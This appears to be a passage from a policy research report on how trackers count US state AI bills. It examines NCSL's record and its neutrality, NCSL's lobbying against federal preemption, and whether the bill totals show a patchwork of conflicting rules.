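For its tracker, the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data downloaded more than 1.4 million bills and searched their titles and, where it could, their full text for about 128 keyword patterns. It sorts the matches into "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, and "adjacent" bills, which mention AI within another field such as health care. Its researchers checked the patterns against about 650 hand-sorted bills and dropped 36 patterns, including "bias" and "token", that turned up too often in unrelated bills.

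The center then looks for each bill among its roughly 2,600 NCSL entries. A match shows only that NCSL's staff also thought the bill was about AI, because NCSL lists every AI bill that legislators introduce. The center's site is therefore misleading when it describes the matches as bills that "advanced in the legislative process".

The 2,600 is lower than the sum of NCSL's yearly totals, which had passed 3,100 by April 2026. The center may have collected the entries earlier. It also counts a bill number only once if a state used it in two sessions.

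The bills without a match are the most useful for checking NCSL's work. Each is either a bill NCSL missed or a false keyword hit, and a researcher could read a sample to see which is more common.

### Choosing a tracker

The right tracker depends on the question:

- **How fast is state AI lawmaking growing?** MultiState is best for 2024 to 2025, because it covers deepfakes in both years. For earlier years, NCSL's summaries are the fullest source.
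- **What must AI companies now do?** MultiState's list of 26 laws and Gluck and colleagues' list of 20 are both good starting points. It is worth using both, since each has laws that the other lacks.
- **Which states have tried to regulate AI across the whole economy?** IAPP's short list leaves out most of what a reader would otherwise have to remove.
- **What have states proposed on a subject, including bills that failed?** NCSL's database is the natural choice. The Denver tracker can catch bills that NCSL's staff missed.
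- **What did the first AI laws do?** Thompson gave each bill a single theme and a single goal, so those categories, unlike NCSL's topics, add up to the total.

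## Who uses NCSL's record, and is it neutral?

NCSL keeps its record for state lawmakers and their staff, but journalists, think tanks and lobbyists also cite it, often on opposite sides of the argument over federal preemption. NCSL has a stake in that argument because it lobbies to protect states' power to pass their own AI laws. There is little sign that its position affects which bills it lists. The bigger problem is that people on both sides read too much into the totals.

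### How the record reaches lawmakers

Legislators can benefit from the record without opening the database, because NCSL uses it in guides, meetings and briefings. For example, a legislator who opens the AI policy toolkit for an introduction to AI in elections can then see what other states have proposed.

The best-known guide is probably NCSL's *Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a primer from August 2023. It suggests wording for a legal definition of AI, summarizes state and federal activity, and describes the benefits and risks of AI in fields such as hiring, criminal justice and financial services. Three NCSL employees wrote it, including Heather Morton, the analyst who tracks the bills. A bipartisan group of 34 legislators and five legislative staff contributed, according to NCSL (2023).

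The group belonged to what is now NCSL's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy, which is about a decade old. More than 100 people attended the task force's meeting at the 2024 Legislative Summit, NCSL's annual conference, according to *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope* (Tabin, 2024). Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator, described the strategies that helped get his state's AI law passed, which legislators couldn't learn from a list of bills.

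NCSL's staff also brief legislative committees. In April 2026, for example, a staff member spoke to an Alaska House committee while lawmakers there were considering an AI task force, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL expert says states are racing to regulate AI* (2026).

### An example: the Arizona briefing

The Arizona briefing of March 5, 2026, is the source of NCSL's figures of over 1,200 bills and roughly 45 states for 2025. The Arizona House of Representatives' *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists a presentation that day called "National AI Legislative Trends" by Adam Kuckuk of NCSL. Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary gives his name as "Adam Cook Hook". The agenda confirms the speaker, subject and date, but not the numbers. Software that got a name wrong could also have gotten a figure wrong, so anyone relying on the numbers should check the video of the meeting.

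According to the summary, Kuckuk said that at least six legislatures had committees or subcommittees on AI and at least ten had task forces or similar bodies. He compared the main AI laws in Colorado, Utah, California and Texas, and said these laws often include measures to encourage innovation. He also described AI tools that state governments use, such as a Montana ethics chatbot that draws on roughly 70,000 documents.

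He said 26 states had laws about AI in political messaging. Most require a disclosure, but Texas bans some deepfakes in the 30 days before an election and Minnesota in the 90 days before. He warned that federal courts had recently blocked some disclosure laws for treating parody and satire too broadly. A legislator who saw only the status "enacted" in the database could easily miss those rulings and copy a law that a court had already blocked.

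Kuckuk didn't have enough detail with him to fully answer some of the committee's questions, including one about rights over a person's likeness. He offered to follow up with citations and referred members to the toolkit and the database.

Kuckuk works on elections and redistricting, and the Alaska speaker runs an NCSL center on government performance. Neither works in the small program that keeps the record, so other parts of NCSL evidently use it too. Nothing in the summary suggests that Kuckuk recommended one state's approach over another's.

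### What NCSL lobbies for

NCSL is less neutral about federal law. Barrie Tabin, who leads its lobbying on technology, writes in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* (2025) that NCSL's members unanimously approved a resolution on AI in August 2024. The resolution calls on Congress to consult the states. NCSL's position is that federal AI law should set a "strong baseline" of protections that states can add to, so it opposes federal limits on how far states can go.

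The ten-year moratorium would have set such a limit. In May 2025 NCSL wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee to oppose it. NCSL said in its press release that at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills that year, to show that states were leading on AI. Five weeks later, a PolitiFact article published by Poynter (2025) cited NCSL for a count of more than 1,000 bills. Legislators are unlikely to have filed 450 bills in those five weeks, so the press release probably used an old count.

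Tabin told a Vermont House committee that the moratorium's scope was "potentially enormous" and that it could block laws on algorithmic bias, deepfakes and fraud against older people. Tabin also explained the exceptions, including one for laws with criminal penalties, which would have exempted many deepfake laws.

The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. NCSL (2025) opposed this version too, in a letter from its Executive Committee and its then president, Utah state senator Wayne Harper. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

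NCSL continued to oppose preemption after that vote. Its *Technology and Communications 2025 Summit Policy Book* (2025) proposed turning the AI resolution into a policy directive. MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation* (2025) reports that on November 20, 2025, NCSL's Democratic president and Republican president-elect criticized attempts to override state AI laws, whether by executive action or legislation. Their statement called for "partnership, not preemption".

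Three weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order of the kind they had opposed. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to restrict some federal grants to states with AI laws. By mid-June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

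The administration then turned to Congress. Its March 2026 framework recommended federal legislation in seven areas, including the preemption of certain state AI laws, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released the Great American AI Act, the draft with the three-year override. Both proposals conflict with NCSL's position wherever they would stop states from going beyond federal rules.

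State lawmakers sent Congress a letter opposing the June draft, but it is not evidence of NCSL's view, because StateScoop reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, organized it. AI policy was on the agenda again at NCSL's July 2026 summit, according to NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026). Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026) reported that a Connecticut Democrat and a Utah Republican argued at the summit that states could respond to AI's effects on jobs more nimbly than the federal government.

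### Does any of this affect the record?

NCSL could be biased toward a party, toward the states or toward its sponsors, and the evidence is different for each.

**Party bias** looks unlikely. Both parties share NCSL's leadership, and its vote on AI was unanimous. As a rough check, the Republican share of bills was about a quarter both on NCSL's lists for 2019 to 2024 and on the Future of Privacy Forum's separate list for 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they would probably be further apart if NCSL were leaving out many bills from one party.

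**Bias toward the states** is more plausible. NCSL can reasonably call itself nonpartisan, but it has a stake in the preemption debate because its members would lose power under preemption. On May 8, 2025, NCSL gave Vermont lawmakers a research briefing, *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Canada, 2025). One slide listed both "nonpartisan policy research" and lobbying "on Capitol Hill" among NCSL's services. Less than two weeks later, Tabin argued against the moratorium in the same legislature.

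NCSL has no obvious way to gain from distorting the list, though. A high count helps NCSL's case by making the states look active, but it also helps opponents who say there are too many state laws. MultiState, which has no formal role representing legislatures, counted almost as many bills for 2025 as NCSL did. The two lists could contain different bills, but NCSL is unlikely to have padded its total by much.

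NCSL's interest in state power is easier to see in the examples it uses when it lobbies. Tabin's testimony mentioned laws that protect children and older people, which are hard to object to, and gave no examples of state laws that might be badly designed or costly for business. NCSL's letters and testimony are best read as advocacy, even where they use figures from the record.

**Corporate sponsors** get access to legislators. Private-sector members of NCSL's foundation attended the task force's meeting at the 2024 summit, where Evi Fuelle of Credo AI, a company that helps businesses develop AI responsibly, spoke at a session on AI. NCSL's article about the session, *Balancing Act* (2024), disclosed that Credo sponsors the foundation. Fuelle argued that regulation helps businesses by making the rules clear. Credo could also gain from more regulation, since companies would need more help to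 comply.

Sponsors would therefore find it easier to influence who speaks at NCSL's meetings than which bills it lists. A missing bill would be easy to spot because the legislature also publishes it. Topic labels involve more judgment, but the known oddities, such as those with Colorado's S 205 and South Carolina's real estate law, don't seem to favor business or its critics. NCSL also opposed the moratorium, even though Tabin said major tech firms wanted a uniform federal framework.

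None of this rules out a subtler bias. A better test would check whether AI bills that a keyword search finds but NCSL doesn't list differ from the listed ones by party, subject or strictness.

### Do 1,000 bills make a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills as evidence that companies face a costly patchwork of rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, described "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills introduced in 2026. That figure looks more like NCSL's total for 2025, since NCSL had counted only a little over 800 bills for 2026 as of March 20.

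The Free State Foundation used that count of 800 to argue for a federal framework. It warned that a company could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity, and that startups would find this hardest. But it would still let states legislate on criminal law, public education and their own use of AI, and many of the 800 bills fall in those areas. For example, the count includes 188 bills on deepfakes, and many deepfake bills create or amend crimes.

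Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the claim of "1,000+" bills during the 2025 moratorium debate. Adler estimated that roughly 40% of the bills weren't really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. That would leave about 60 out of 1,000. Adler would have been surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier AI development, and expected the vast majority of those to fail.

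Those numbers are about developers, but many more bills would affect businesses that use AI. Gluck and colleagues found that 295 of NCSL's 2025 bills put obligations on industry, including employers, insurers and others that deploy AI. Adler's estimate is a good answer to the claim that 1,000 bills threaten AI labs, but it understates how many could affect businesses in general.

Hayden's memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, covered laws instead of bills. Using data from NCSL and MultiState, Hayden found 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them (12%), in 12 states, had rules specifically for developers or deployers. Many of the others dealt with deepfakes, government use of AI or state budgets.

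The figure of 33 may be too low. MultiState's list has 26 such laws from 2025 alone, which would leave only seven for the previous two years. Hayden also lists laws on high-risk automated decisions in 13 states, though some of these apply only to government. But even if the true number were twice as high, most state AI laws would still set no such rules. Hayden accepts that a narrow version of preemption could be useful.

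*More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), written for the center-right think tank American Enterprise Institute, also found that state AI legislation is less dramatic than the bill totals suggest. The largest group of 2025 bills, 20% of the total, was about how state agencies buy, use and oversee AI.

However, a count of only 12 states that regulate AI companies doesn't show that the burden is small, because a few strict laws can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. An AI company that sells the same model across the country has to comply with California's rules or stop serving California, even if no other state has a similar law. New York and California enacted the strictest safety rules for AI developers in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

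How hard it is to comply with many state AI laws depends partly on whether they conflict. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that borrowed from the California and New York laws and added an independent audit, ABC News reported. A developer that already complied with those two laws would have done much of the work the Illinois bill required. Adler asked critics of state regulation to point to actual contradictions instead of citing the number of bills.

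At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that states could define AI products differently, and that the cost of complying might drive some services out of some states. These are real difficulties for companies, but the age-verification example isn't specific to AI, and the worry about definitions partly concerns laws that states haven't passed yet.

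Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same panel that states could test different approaches for Congress to learn from. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to the proposed Frontier AI Act's three-year override of state law, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

A count of bills can't show whether two laws conflict. Someone has to compare the texts.
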